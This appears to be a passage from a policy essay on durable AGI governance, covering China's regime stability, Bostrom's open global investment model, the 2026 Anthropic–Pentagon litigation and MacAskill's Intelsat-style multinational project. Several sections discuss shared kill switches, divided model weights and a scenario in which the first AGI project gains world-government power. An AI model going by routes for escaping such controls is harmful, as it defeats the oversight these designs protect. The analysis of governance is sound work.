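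Critics reply that a country that is behind loses little by praising restraint, and that China might talk differently if it were winning. They point to its decades of effort to build a chip industry as a sign of its ambition. Graylin estimates that the best Chinese models are only two or three months behind American ones, so China may now have more to lose by praising restraint than it did before. But he compares only released models, and the leading American companies have stronger ones they have not released.

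The two sides also disagree about censorship. Critics observe that nobody in China could safely argue in public that the American government would be the better steward of AI. Defenders answer that censors concentrate on a short list of subjects, including the Party, Xi, Tibet and Taiwan, and leave people free to discuss the dangers of AI. Both points can be true, and together they reveal a serious weakness. A Chinese scientist can warn publicly that AI may be dangerous, but one who thinks the government is handling it recklessly has to tell officials privately and hope they listen, while a scientist in the United States could take the same concern about their own government to a newspaper.

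The evidence about Xi's motives gives the claim little support. Xi and his family suffered during the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval of 1966 to 1976. Shih says that many people of that generation concluded that China needed to liberalise, whereas Xi concluded that one should always be on the winning side. Shih infers this from Xi's career, and nobody outside the leadership can be sure what Xi believes. Without better evidence about Xi's aims, the case for China has to rest on patience and control.

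### Bad news

Officials who fear their superiors have reason to hide problems from them. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) write that long-ruling leaders who hold power personally tend to surround themselves with "yes men", lose touch with the public and make mistakes. Patel mentions a well-known case from 2024, when Xi asked why China had so few billion-dollar technology start-ups, and observers wondered whether anyone had dared to tell him about his own crackdown.

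Shih thinks the problem is more complicated than ignorance. He says Xi spends about 270 days a year in policy meetings, and that experts who lecture to the Politburo, the Party's leading body of about two dozen people, face questions they have not seen in advance. He suspects that Xi is better prepared than American leaders. But Xi has moved many decisions from the Politburo Standing Committee, whose members were formally equals and sometimes overruled the leader, to small groups where nearly everyone is his junior. Nobody in those groups would openly disagree with him. People close to the leaders also choose which experts they hear.

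During the pandemic, China's leadership sometimes received good advice and rejected it. Shih and his co-authors found that experts had told the government American mRNA vaccines were better than Chinese ones. The government believed them but sold only Chinese vaccines at home to help its own drug companies. Shih says protecting the Party and the state's important tools almost always comes before technical advice.

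This weakens his own argument about AI. A party that puts power first has a reason to stop an AI that threatens its power, but it might keep a dangerous system running if stopping it would hurt a favoured state company or give the United States an advantage. An engineer's warning would have to reach the leader and persuade him that the AI threatened the Party's power.

### Sudden reversals

For almost three years China tried to eliminate Covid-19 with mass testing and lockdowns, and officials presented the policy as proof that their system valued life. In late November 2022 people protested in several cities. On 7 December the government abandoned most of the controls, in winter, when many of the oldest people were not fully vaccinated. It had also decided against buying large amounts of Paxlovid, an American antiviral drug. Shih thinks that decision may have been political.

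Defenders can say that the reversal corrected a mistake. The leadership dropped the policy within days of accepting that it had failed, while an elected government might have spent months arguing with its legislature and courts. They can add that democracies reverse themselves too, as the United States did when it withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran.

Both points are fair, but the correction came very late, and the rush left hospitals little time to prepare. A leader who can reverse policy in a week can abandon good policies as well as bad ones. A foreign government that had slowed its own AI programme in return for a Chinese promise would have no court to appeal to if China broke it, and perhaps no warning. The protests probably also helped bring about the change. If AI surveillance had let the police find the organisers before anyone reached the street, the leadership might have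 kept the policy even longer.

### How long autocracies last

A government that falls after ten years cannot keep a twenty-year promise. The political scientist Barbara Geddes (1999) classified autocracies by who controls policy and appointments: the officer corps in a military regime, one individual in a personalist regime, and an organised party in a single-party regime. She calculated the lifespans of regimes that had existed at any time since 1946 and lasted at least three years.

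| Type of regime | Average duration | Average age of those surviving in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Military | About 9 years | 7 years |
| Personalist | About 15 years | Almost 19 years |
| Single-party | Almost 23 years | 35 years |

If single-party regimes failed at a constant rate, an average life of 23 years would mean a yearly risk of about 4.3% and a 41% chance of lasting another 20 years. Their actual chance was probably higher, because the average includes regimes that had not yet ended.

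Geddes explains the differences with simple games between factions. Military officers care most about keeping the army united, so when they disagree over policy, many would rather return to barracks than risk fighting one another. Party officials have no such alternative and want to stay in office. In her illustration, a rival faction gets 8 if it shares office with the leader's faction, 3 if the leader excludes it while the party still rules, and 5 if the party falls and it holds office in opposition. The leader's faction gets 10 if it shares office and 9 if it rules alone. Both factions do best by sharing, which is why established parties usually co-opt their rivals instead of expelling them.

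The incentives change when one person dominates. The leader's inner circle may then gain by excluding rivals, because fewer people share the spoils. Those excluded may face poverty, prison or assassination. China has moved in this direction. Shih says that Politburo members once had some freedom in their own fields, but that Xi now purges those who are slow to comply. He suspects that Xi chooses colleagues who do not trust one another so that they cannot unite against him.

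As power passes from the party to one man, his shorter planning horizon also matters more. If s is the chance of keeping power each year, the later benefit of keeping a promise is s/(1 − s), which is 49 units for a party with a 98% chance but only 9 for a leader with a 90% chance. These chances are illustrative, but they show that a long-lived party can have good reason to honour a promise that its ageing leader has less reason to keep.

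Geddes, Wright and Frantz later built a larger data set, covering 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*. The median regime lasted 14 years, and the median for military and personalist regimes was only 8. Regimes survived the fall of their leader about half the time. Leaders lost power considerably more often than regimes did in dominant-party regimes (the paper's broader term for rule by an organised party), but about as often in personalist regimes.

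The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, longer than the Soviet Union existed, so it has already far exceeded these averages. Its survival is much weaker evidence of policy continuity. The party collectivised farming and later dismantled the collective farms, and it suppressed private business before coming to depend on it.

### Succession

Xi is 73, and Shih says there is no plan for his succession. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain that autocrats usually avoid naming an heir because an heir can gather supporters and take over early. In Kazakhstan, Nursultan Nazarbayev handed the presidency to a chosen successor in 2019 and kept a powerful post for himself. In January 2022, the successor used a wave of protests to force Nazarbayev out of that post and arrest some of his allies.

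Xi Jinping may stay in power for a long time. China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz counted thirteen authoritarian leaders who extended their terms between 1992 and 2009, twelve of whom ruled for at least another decade or died in office.

Autocratic regimes usually survive a leader's natural death in office. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016) reports a study by Frantz and Kendall-Taylor of all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. After other kinds of exit, such as coups, revolts and term limits, the figures were 43% and 32%. Part of this gap exists because coups and revolts usually happen when a regime is already in trouble. But the elite also has good reason to unite behind a new leader, because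 all of its members could lose their privileges in a power struggle.

The risk of collapse was greater where one person had replaced the institutions. After the leader's death, 22% of highly personalised dictatorships collapsed, compared with 6% of dictatorships with a strong party or another established institution. China has both a strong party and a dominant leader, so its risk may lie between the two.

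Shih expects the transition after Xi to be harder than the one after Mao's death in 1976. Senior officials then had known one another for decades and settled most matters peacefully, while today's Politburo members often come from separate bureaucracies and have little reason to trust each other. If Xi died suddenly, Shih thinks China would have at least a financial crisis, because the officials who stop money from leaving the country would no longer fear punishment from Beijing.

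AI policy could change even if the transition went smoothly. Ding, who wants brakes on AI, owes his position to Xi's personal trust. Shih cannot fully explain that trust, because the two men worked together directly for only one year before Xi became leader. A new leader might well replace Ding and abandon the brakes he wants.

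## The case for companies under settled property law

Property law usually survives changes of leader. People who buy shares in an American company expect to still own them after the next election, whoever wins, and Nick Bostrom bases his proposal for governing AGI on that expectation. In his model, which he calls open global investment, one or more companies develop AGI, people and governments around the world can buy shares in them, and the host country's government sets the safety rules. Bostrom considers the model very imperfect and defends it only in comparison with alternatives that governments might realistically adopt. He intends it mainly for the years before full superintelligence, which he thinks may require fundamentally different governance.

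### A company the world could buy

Bostrom's most detailed example is an American company called AGI Corp. It sells shares on a stock exchange and may buy up its competitors, while the government waives antitrust enforcement and makes it harder for rivals to get advanced chips. Every share earns part of the profits, but votes differ by class. Class A shares carry 1 vote each, and anyone in the world can buy them. Class B shares carry 10 votes each, and class C shares carry 1,000. The company might sell these two classes only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, and might give class C shares to its founders or other key parties. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could also invest, perhaps up to 20% per country.

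Bostrom's vote counts are only illustrative, but they show how much control can differ from ownership. The table adds an invented split of the shares.

| Class | Votes per share | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90% | 31% |
| B | 10 | 9.9% | 34% |
| C | 1,000 | 0.1% | 35% |

Here the holders of 0.1% of the shares have more than a third of the votes. That could protect a careful founder from impatient investors, but it could also make it harder for careful investors to restrain a reckless founder.

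The American government could still block a dangerous product, or stop work on more advanced models until AGI Corp met safety standards. It would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. Such a promise is time-inconsistent, because keeping it costs the government little before AGI Corp makes money and a great deal afterwards.

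Bostrom therefore looks for ways to deter Washington from breaking the promise. Officials could repeat it in public and write it into laws and treaties. The company could hold some of its intellectual property through overseas companies, borrowing methods from oil and mining firms that operate where courts are weak. It could also place data centres and copies of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, in several countries. Washington could then seize only part of the company, and other governments could seize the rest if Washington broke the promise.

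His most unusual safeguard is a shared off switch. Each of M countries holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message to the American data centres, which keep running as long as at least N messages arrive. To halt the company's work, at least M − N + 1 countries must withhold their messages. If nine countries hold keys and the data centres need four messages, any six countries can do this.

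These safeguards would give thieves more places from which to steal the weights. The six governments that could stop the data centres to enforce a contract could also do so to extract concessions. A president who feared a shutdown might seize the company before anyone could order one.

### Why old rules might hold

Bostrom mainly argues that courts, investors and governments have long experience applying property law, while an institution invented for AGI would face its first serious test when the stakes were highest. Aschenbrenner trusts old constitutions over new company boards for much the same reason. Bostrom also thinks an international agency with real powers could take years or decades to develop, whereas companies that sell shares already exist.

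He also expects wide ownership to create defenders, because a seizure would hurt any politicians, pension funds and wealthy families who own part of AGI Corp. Multinational companies sometimes recruit prominent local families as co-investors for this reason when they build in countries with unreliable courts. But foreign shareholders would have no seats in the legislature, unlike England's lenders after 1688. A government that compensated American investors and took only the foreigners' shares would face much less resistance at home.

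Foreign investors might also have less reason to race. A government that owns part of the leading company shares in its success, so it loses less by coming second. Bostrom expects only a marginal effect at present, and accepts that China might continue its own AGI projects even if it trusted the United States to respect its shares.

Another advantage he sees is that the company and the government could check each other. A secret state project has fewer people watching it. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Vice President Harry Truman didn't learn of it until after President Roosevelt died.

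However, property law does not make owners careful. The safety of AGI Corp would depend largely on the host government's rules, so Bostrom's model is open to the same doubts about whether any government keeps its rules for twenty years. He concedes that if AI advances very quickly, ordinary regulation will be too slow, and much will depend on the values and competence of whoever holds the key positions. He suggests regular meetings with a government task force, or officials who work inside the company. A few people might then decide, month by month, how dangerous AGI Corp's products are allowed to be, even if settled law determines who owns the company for decades.

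Some critics add that the model would reward founders and early investors for increasing the danger to everyone else. Bostrom has answered that governments do not normally tax people for raising such risks, and that praise and blame are better tools. He would accept higher taxes on AGI companies, though not rates close to 100%.

### Whether investors would share AGI more equally

A US national project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States, even though it may sound more democratic than a private company. Bostrom compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is G = 1 − 2B, where B is the area under a curve that ranks the world's people from the smallest holder to the largest and plots the total share held by each fraction of the population.

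Suppose that all Americans have an equal stake in a national project and nobody else has any. The Lorenz curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of the world's population and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle, so B = ½ × 0.042 = 0.021, and the Gini coefficient G is about 0.96. The Gini coefficient of global wealth is about 0.89. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, since shares are more concentrated than wealth in general. In the United States, for example, the richest 1% own 54% of public shares but only about 35% of wealth.

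His conclusion that investor ownership is more equal depends heavily on that estimate. If a fraction z of people own no shares, and the Gini coefficient among the owners is g, the coefficient for everyone is z + (1 − z)g. If 20% of the world's people own shares, directly or through a pension fund, and g is 0.8, the coefficient for everyone is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, the same as for the national project.

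The comparison also treats profits and influence as though people held them in the same proportions. Special share classes would concentrate votes further, and three asset managers already control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies. Bostrom likens these managers to elected representatives, although people choose a pension fund for its returns more often than for how it votes. But he also favours the national project by assuming that Americans would have equal influence over it, which they would not really have. Taxes on AGI Corp could also pay for services to people who own no shares. The figures are good evidence against the assumption that a national project must be fairer to the world, but they don't show which kind of owner would be more careful or last longer.

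### Why an AGI company may be easy to seize

Governments can control a company closely without owning it. The Pentagon is the main buyer of many weapons, issues security clearances and places its own staff in factories. The president can also use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept government orders and fill them first. Bostrom observes that defence contractors have nevertheless protected themselves fairly well by lobbying, hiring former officials and building factories in politically important districts.

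He thinks AGI companies may be more vulnerable. They could also lobby and hire former officials, but they would probably employ few people relative to their value, and voters might blame them for job losses elsewhere. Their enormous profits and importance to national security would also make them tempting targets.

Critics also object that the model does not transfer to China, which limits foreign investment and directs its companies. Bostrom presents open global investment as a model that any technologically capable country could host, yet few foreign investors would rely on a Chinese promise to leave companies independent after the crackdown that began with Ant Group. He has replied that a country's lack of suitable laws makes the model less likely there but no less desirable, and that strong demand for American bonds shows that investors still trust American promises. But a government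 that wants to keep borrowing has a strong reason to repay its bonds and no comparable reason to leave a decisive military technology in private hands.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government came close to forcing Anthropic to give up control over how the military used its AI model, Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,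 argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that excludes a company from sensitive military systems, or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

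Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon (Huamani 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

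Many agencies cut off access within days, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it. The company feared losing 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and billions of dollars overall in 2026. Hegseth's announcement might have done even more damage if officials had enforced it literally, because Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, also sell services to the military. In court, the Justice Department interpreted the measures much more narrowly, saying that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

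Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law that Hegseth used | Military procurement law, section 3252 | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Blocked the measures on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September |
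| Central reason | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon had good grounds to see a security risk |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin noted that the procurement law concerns sabotage by an adversary. Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally applied the label, the Pentagon's negotiator wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". Lin also struck down Hegseth's order to contractors and barred agencies from carrying out Trump's ban, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

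The majority in Washington deferred much more to the Pentagon. The judges found that Claude's restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Lin had examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals judges also accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. They held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, and that weighing such risks was the job of the president and the secretary.

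On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic has defeated one label but remains subject to the other unless the court reverses this ruling too.

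The evidence for Bostrom's premise is mixed. The government took no shares, weights or data centres, and Anthropic kept its two restrictions. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI were still preparing to sell shares to the public, so investors evidently did not expect an imminent seizure. A court blocked the harshest measures within four weeks. Retired military leaders, 149 former judges, technology trade groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic, which fits Bostrom's expectation that influential people will defend a company's independence.

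But shareholders can keep legal title and still lose much of what makes ownership valuable if a government cuts off the company's customers or forces it to supply a product on the government's terms. Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so no court ruled on whether he could have used it in this way. Four weeks may also be too long if AI is advancing quickly.

People who want elected governments to steer AI may think the appeals court was right, since voters did not choose Amodei to set limits on the military. That argument is much stronger as a defence of the Pentagon's right to buy from someone else, which Anthropic accepted, than as a defence of punishing a supplier for criticising the government in public.

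### Protecting a company's purpose

Secure ownership would not stop the owners themselves from abandoning a company's promises. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects.

The law lets directors sacrifice profit but gives them little reason to fear the consequences if they don't. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Foreign governments that bought into AGI Corp could therefore go to court, as Bostrom suggests. Since 2020 an ordinary majority of shareholder votes has been enough to turn a public benefit corporation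 back into a conventional company.

Anthropic added a further layer in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic chose the first five trustees, who had no financial stake in the company, and the trustees now elect their successors to one-year terms. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them appoint one director at first and, in stages, a majority of the board. The directors oversee the chief executive in the usual way. Investors who want quick profits therefore cannot simply vote in a new board.

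Shareholders may be able to change the trust, though. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a large enough supermajority could alter the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trustees gained power. It described this as a failsafe for an experimental design, which is reasonable, since trustees who choose their own successors could also govern badly. But it did not say how large the majorities must be, and the strength of the arrangement depends on that. If a few large investors hold most of the votes, even an 80% threshold might be easy to reach.

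The trust also protects the choice of directors better than any particular promise. It was in place when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. The only other evidence of how nonprofit control works at a leading AI developer comes from OpenAI, which reorganised in 2025 under pressure to raise money.

### What foundation-owned companies show

Denmark has much longer experience with owners who cannot sell the company for personal gain. Many of its largest companies belong to industrial foundations, which are nonprofits that have no owners and follow their founder's charter. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 77% of the votes in the drug company Novo Nordisk but only about 28% of the capital. The Carlsberg Foundation, which the brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up in 1876, controls Carlsberg in a similar way. An outside body, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters, elects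 the foundation's board, whereas Anthropic's trustees choose one another.

Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and three co-authors compared foundation-owned Danish companies with other Danish companies in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). They found that the foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Advocates usually cite this research as showing that a foundation-owned company has a 60% chance of surviving 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies. At a constant rate, these figures imply that about 1.3% of foundation-owned companies and 5.6% of the others disappear each year, and that about 77% and 32% last 20 years.

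Some of this gap probably has little to do with good stewardship. Founders tend to give foundations companies that are already large and healthy, which survive longer under any owner. A foundation that holds most of the votes can also refuse every takeover, while a thriving company with ordinary shareholders may disappear from the records because a competitor bought it at a high price. The studies also measure survival, which is easier than keeping to a purpose, since a brewery can change almost everything it does and still count as having survived.

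Foundations also respond to commercial pressure. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk lost ground to Eli Lilly in the market for obesity drugs, its foundation pushed out the company's chair and most of the board to speed up change. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter once required it to own more than half of the company's capital. In 2007, when Carlsberg needed money to buy part of a British rival, the foundation lowered the minimum to a quarter and kept its majority of the votes. AI developers need far more outside money than a brewery does, and much sooner, so their investors are better placed to ask for votes as well.

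## The case for sharing control among countries

American policy can change at an election, China's might change when Xi dies, and a company's can change when it needs money. Someone who accepts all three criticisms may conclude that looking for one reliable leader is a mistake. If several governments must agree before any of them can take a dangerous step, nobody has to depend on a single government behaving well for decades.

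### Three keepers

Suppose three governments share control of an AI project, and each has a 30% chance of approving a dangerous step over the next twenty years. If one government had sole control, the risk would be 30%. If all three must approve, and their decisions are independent, the risk is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Sharing control therefore cuts the risk to about one-eleventh, even if no government becomes more reliable.

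However, governments often fail for the same reason. A war, or a report that a rival is about to build superintelligence, could frighten all three at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a shock, and it would make all three fail. For each government's total risk to stay at 30%, its risk without a shock must be about 22.2%, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222 = 0.3. The chance that all three fail is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222³, or about 11%. That is about four times the earlier figure, but still well below 30%.

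Requiring all three governments to agree also makes it harder to take sensible steps, such as correcting a bad safety rule. If each has an independent 30% chance of refusing such a step, perhaps because it distrusts the others, all three agree only 34% of the time. The table compares four voting rules.

| Approvals needed | Dangerous step passes, independent failures | Dangerous step passes, with shared shocks | Sensible step blocked |
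|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 65.7% | 57.7% | 2.7% |
| Any two | 21.6% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| The leading country and one other | 15.3% | 17.9% | 36.3% |
| All three | 2.7% | 11.0% | 65.7% |

Shared shocks hardly affect the rule requiring any two approvals, but they remove much of the advantage of requiring all three. The harm from deadlock depends on what happens while the governments disagree. If an AI system stays off until they agree, they lose time and perhaps their lead, but if training continues until they agree to stop it, deadlock could be disastrous. A careful design would therefore require many approvals to go ahead and few to stop.

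### An Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher Will MacAskill set out a detailed plan for shared control in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He modelled it on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. MacAskill favours the plan only tentatively and expects many of its details to be wrong. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most of the research in the series is closer to work in progress, and Forethought does not plan to take it further.

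MacAskill thinks most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI, so that it can slow down or pause for a few months without losing to a competitor, and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan supplies essential parts too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. Members would agree not to train models above a set amount of computation without the project's permission, and the project would pay one or more companies to build AGI. Other countries that stayed out of frontier training would receive access to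 the models and some of the shares. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade with members.

Voting power would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that keep the rules, and later members and private investors could buy the remaining 23%, although only countries could vote. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or setting limits on the values it follows, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

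The United States would then need the support of five other founders and almost 15% more of the votes. Since the other founders hold only 15%, it would have to win over nearly all of them or attract support from later members. But if companies bought all of the 23% and those shares weren't counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, slightly more than two-thirds. It would then need only the five other founders, and MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out that requirement.

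Physical safeguards would back up the votes. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, with kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require at least six of the nine.

MacAskill gives two reasons why a coalition of democracies is less likely than a single democracy to become authoritarian. First, each member will demand checks because it fears the others. Second, few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is less likely to want to be one than a single leader chosen at random. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting such power, the chance that at least five did would be about 0.09%.

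That second argument is much weaker when votes are unequal. With 52% of the votes, the American president is always the deciding voter on ordinary matters, and the relevant risk is 10% again. MacAskill's list of major decisions does not include starting a larger training run, although development would have to follow a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. The protection against dictatorship therefore depends heavily on which decisions count as major under the treaty.

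### Which checks would still work

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the checks matter because the first project to build AGI might become powerful enough to act as a world government if AGI quickly led to superintelligence. Whoever controlled the project would decide what values its systems followed, and could keep control of later systems. The argument depends on AI improving very quickly inside one project, which Forethought considers uncertain but too plausible to ignore.

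| Who runs the project | Check from outside | Check from inside |
|---|---|---|
| A company | Its government can monitor it and take control by force | A board and shareholders, whom the chief executive might outwit or ignore |
| One government | Other countries can threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment | The country's own constitution |
| Several governments | Few countries outside are strong enough | Members can oppose one that becomes authoritarian |

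On this account, a company is the least likely of the three to rule the world, because its government starts with far more force. Forethought still prefers a project run by governments. Company boards were never designed to control political power, and a government that saw a company becoming that powerful would probably take it over hastily, without consulting its allies. Bostrom's open global investment model is meant to keep the company and the government separate so that each can check the other. This would work only if the government refrained from taking over the company.

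Sharing control among several governments weakens the outside checks on it but adds checks from within. Few countries could threaten a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain. If its members failed to restrain their leader, that leader would have more power than the United States would have had alone. The plan therefore needs members that would use their kill switches against an ally, but most of the proposed founders rely on the United States for their defence.

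Forethought would limit control to democracies, partly because a world vote might favour authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. Limiting membership also leaves most of humanity without a vote. MacAskill accepts that this is unjust to them but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything.

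### How long Intelsat lasted

Intelsat shows that a leading country will sometimes share a strategic technology that it could have developed alone. According to MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the American government wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system that served only rich countries. The government committed to an international system before consulting any allies.

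Votes depended on how much each country used the system. The United States began with 60.1% of the vote, and the interim agreement guaranteed it at least 50.5%. On fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed 12.5% from other members, which meant winning some European support. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it indefinitely. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

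In return for these favourable terms, the United States had promised to negotiate permanent ones later. The permanent terms took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. The American share was 23% by 1985 (Cowhey and Aronson, *The Great Satellite Shootout*, 1985) and 21.8% in July 2001, according to *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), a study by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

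The United States got its way in Intelsat even when it lost votes. The members had agreed to build a single global system, and the permanent treaty let Intelsat object to rivals that would cause it "significant economic harm". When an American company called Orion applied to launch its own transatlantic satellites in 1983, Intelsat's assembly voted unanimously against the plan. President Reagan nevertheless decided in November 1984 that the national interest required competing systems. *Communication Breakdown* (Katkin, 2005) describes how every member except the United States then backed a resolution urging countries not to take part in such systems across the Atlantic, and how the American regulator soon authorised one anyway.

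Washington could ignore the vote because Intelsat needed American customers. About half of its traffic began or ended in the United States. Large users also had a financial reason to leave, as Cowhey and Aronson explain. Intelsat charged the same price for a service on busy and quiet routes, so countries with heavy traffic paid more than their calls cost to carry.

Competition then removed the original reasons for a shared system. The first private rival launched in 1988, the year AT&T completed a fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic. By 1999 only seventeen of more than 200 commercial satellites in geostationary orbit belonged to Intelsat. Economists in the Clinton administration argued in the White House's *Towards Competition in International Satellite Services* that private companies could now provide most of what had once needed a treaty. Hecker (2005) writes in *Market Developments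 in the Global Satellite Services Industry* that Intelsat's decision-makers also wanted change, because decisions among governments were too slow for a competitive market. By then the organisation was seeking consensus among 143 members.

Intelsat's members resolved in 1999 to turn it into a private company. In March 2000 Congress passed a law that would shut Intelsat out of much of the American market unless it privatised on Congress's terms, and in July 2001 the business passed to a new company in Bermuda. A small treaty organisation, ITSO, remained to protect service to poor and remote countries. It still has 149 member states, and ITSO (2026) describes its present job as overseeing SES, which bought Intelsat in 2025.

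| Part of the arrangement | Ended | Years from 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed American majority | 1973 | 9 |
| Management by an American company | 1979 | 15 |
| American support for a single global system | 1984 | 20 |
| Ownership by the members | 2001 | 37 |
| Treaty protection for poorly served countries | Still in force | 62 |

Intelsat lasted 37 years and eight American presidencies, which is better than most of the commitments described so far. But American support for a single system, the promise that mattered most to the other members, lasted only 20 years and ended when the United States, the largest member, changed its mind. Intelsat is also a single case, and MacAskill and Hadshar chose it partly because it had succeeded. The end of the single system did little harm, since more satellites meant cheaper calls. But if a leading country abandoned a shared AGI project and let its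 companies compete again, the race that the project was meant to stop would resume.

### Slow treaties and easy exits

Critics say that treaties take too long, but Intelsat's founders needed only two years to get from the American law of August 1962 to the interim agreement of August 1964. They were quick because the United States was in a hurry, the Europeans negotiated as a group, and everyone postponed the hardest questions. The permanent terms took another four years of negotiation and ratification. An AGI treaty could easily take longer, because the technology matters more to armies and because allies that supply essential equipment can hold out for a better deal. MacAskill therefore proposes preparing a design now, so that governments can act quickly if a shock changes their minds.

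His draft treaty would also be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. Temporary terms suited Intelsat's European members because they expected the American lead to shrink, which would give them more bargaining power in the later talks. But a lead in AGI might grow. Forethought concedes that the United States would then be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. An ally with little to offer by then could not make it negotiate.

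A member can also leave, or stay and ignore the rules, as the United States did in 1984. This is the time inconsistency problem again, because the United States gains from its allies' money, researchers and chip-making equipment before AGI exists but may need none of them afterwards. The kill switches and divided weights are supposed to deter members from leaving. They would do more to protect the existing model than to prevent a new one, since a country with half of the data centres and most of the leading companies could probably train its own. MacAskill also doubts that Washington would accept foreign kill switches on American soil. He mentions a weaker version in which each founder could destroy only the chips it owns.

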